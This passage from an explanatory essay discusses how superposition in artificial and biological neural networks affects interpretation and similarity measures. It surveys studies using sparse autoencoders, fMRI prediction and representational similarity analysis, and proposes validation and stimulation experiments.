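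Sparse component analysis avoids that mistake but can't detect the strong form of superposition. In its original form, it looks for rarely active signals along perpendicular directions, so it can't find more signals than dimensions. According to Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, it separates computations that are "mixed together in individual neurons", including in the motor cortex. Its success there shows that a rotation can explain at least some mixed neurons.

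Other studies remove superposition from a language model before using it to predict brain activity. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) converted word embeddings into a larger set of sparse concepts and used these to predict fMRI responses to stories. The predictions were about as accurate as those from ordinary embeddings, and the weights were easier to interpret, which helped separate the brain's overlapping maps of time, space and number. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used autoencoder latents from language models, together with a measure of how unexpected each word was, to interpret responses in the language cortex.

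A voxel that responds only to numbers would be easier to describe with a "number" latent than with hundreds of mixed embedding dimensions. The same would be true of a voxel whose cells represent thousands of features in superposition, if the voxel responds to numbers overall. Interpretability would improve equally for both voxels, because the superposition that the latent untangles is in the language model.

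### Identical features that look different

Superposition could also hide similarities between two brains, or between a brain and a network. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starts. The two networks combined the features differently in their units, so few units in one had a close match in the other. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

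Comparing autoencoder latents instead of units greatly improved the match between pairs of networks with 16 or 32 units. The match got worse for networks with 8 units, perhaps because those pairs had fewer features in common. In trained image classifiers, the match usually improved, but it got worse in a middle layer of ResNet50.

Autoencoder latents from ResNet50 also predicted human fMRI responses to photographs 13.9 per cent better than its units did, and the gain for another network was 3.5 per cent. Again, only the model's side of the comparison changed. Longon and colleagues considered the voxel data too limited to train reliable autoencoders on the brain, and write that it is "uncertain that brains exhibit superposition at all". They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might improve predictions by constructing new features rather than recovering those in the network.

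*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the effect can be for representational similarity analysis. This common method measures how similar each system's activity is for each pair of stimuli, then correlates the two systems' results. If two systems hold the same n features in random directions across m units, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). Two systems with 100 units each and the same 1,000 features would score only about 0.09.

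Two systems with less in common can score higher. By the same calculation, two systems that have 500 units each and share only half of their 1,000 features score about 0.17. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. They also found that latents usually matched better than units between trained vision networks, as the theory predicts.

Recording only some of a brain's neurons could lower the score just as much. Suppose two brains represent the same 1,000 features in perpendicular directions across 1,000 neurons, but with different rotations. With all the neurons, the score would be 1. With 100 randomly chosen neurons from each brain, it would be about 0.1, almost the same as for the two systems in superposition. A low score between recordings is therefore weak evidence of different features and no evidence of superposition.

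Liu and colleagues say it is still open whether their results transfer to biological recordings. That depends on whether sparse features in superposition describe the neural activity well, and on how good the autoencoders trained on it are. Their theory also assumes that different systems arrange their features differently, but they note that some tuning, such as the responses of face cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species, which suggests that prominent features may have dedicated neurons.

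### Trying the analysis on a network with known features

Researchers could test what a biological analysis can detect by applying it to artificial networks whose features they know. One network might have one feature per unit, another might have 1,000 perpendicular features randomly rotated across 1,000 units, and a third might have 10,000 features in superposition. The researchers would keep 100 units from each, turn their activity into firing rates, and draw random spike counts with a fluctuating gain. They would also assign some spikes to the wrong unit and use no more stimuli than a patient could see or hear in a session.

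A colleague who didn't know which network was which would then run the whole analysis, from selecting responsive cells to the final claim about superposition. If the first two networks gave the same result, that result would not be evidence of superposition in a brain. If they gave different results, the researchers could reduce the sample or add noise until the difference disappeared, to learn how large a recording they need.

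Existing studies have done parts of this test. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a standard analysis to simulated neurons with known properties, and Yan and Hayden simulated concept cells. Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used networks with known features, but they could read every unit without noise. Chun and colleagues removed inputs from a language model's data and checked their estimates against the full set. Their uncorrected estimate of dimensionality was far too low when they used a tenth of the 483 sentences. None of these studies combined known features with a small sample of units, spike-like noise and a test for superposition.

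### Stimulating chosen cells

Experimenters can also test whether the brain uses a proposed feature by activating the cells that represent it. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues used light to activate selected neurons in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Activating neurons that preferred one orientation led the mice to respond as if they had seen it. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues activated cells in the hippocampus that normally fire where a mouse receives a reward, and the mouse behaved as if it had reached that place.

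Both groups selected cells with similar preferences, so their results don't depend on whether combinations of polysemantic neurons represent features. To test that idea, an experimenter would estimate a feature's direction from recordings, then reproduce the corresponding activity pattern in cells that don't individually prefer the feature. As a control, the experimenter would activate the same cells by the same total amount but shuffle the amounts among them. If the animal reported the feature only in response to the predicted pattern, that would be good evidence that the brain uses that direction.

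Testing for overlap between features is harder because stimulating only some of the cells can itself cause interference. In the four-neuron example, an experimenter who could control only neurons 1 and 2 might try to produce a clock by setting each to 0.5. With neurons 3 and 4 at zero, the reading from the full area would be 0.5 for the clock, but also 0.35 each for the dog and the lipstick. The animal might then confuse the three, even though their patterns are perpendicular. To produce the clock alone, the experimenter would also have to raise neuron 4 and suppress neuron 3.
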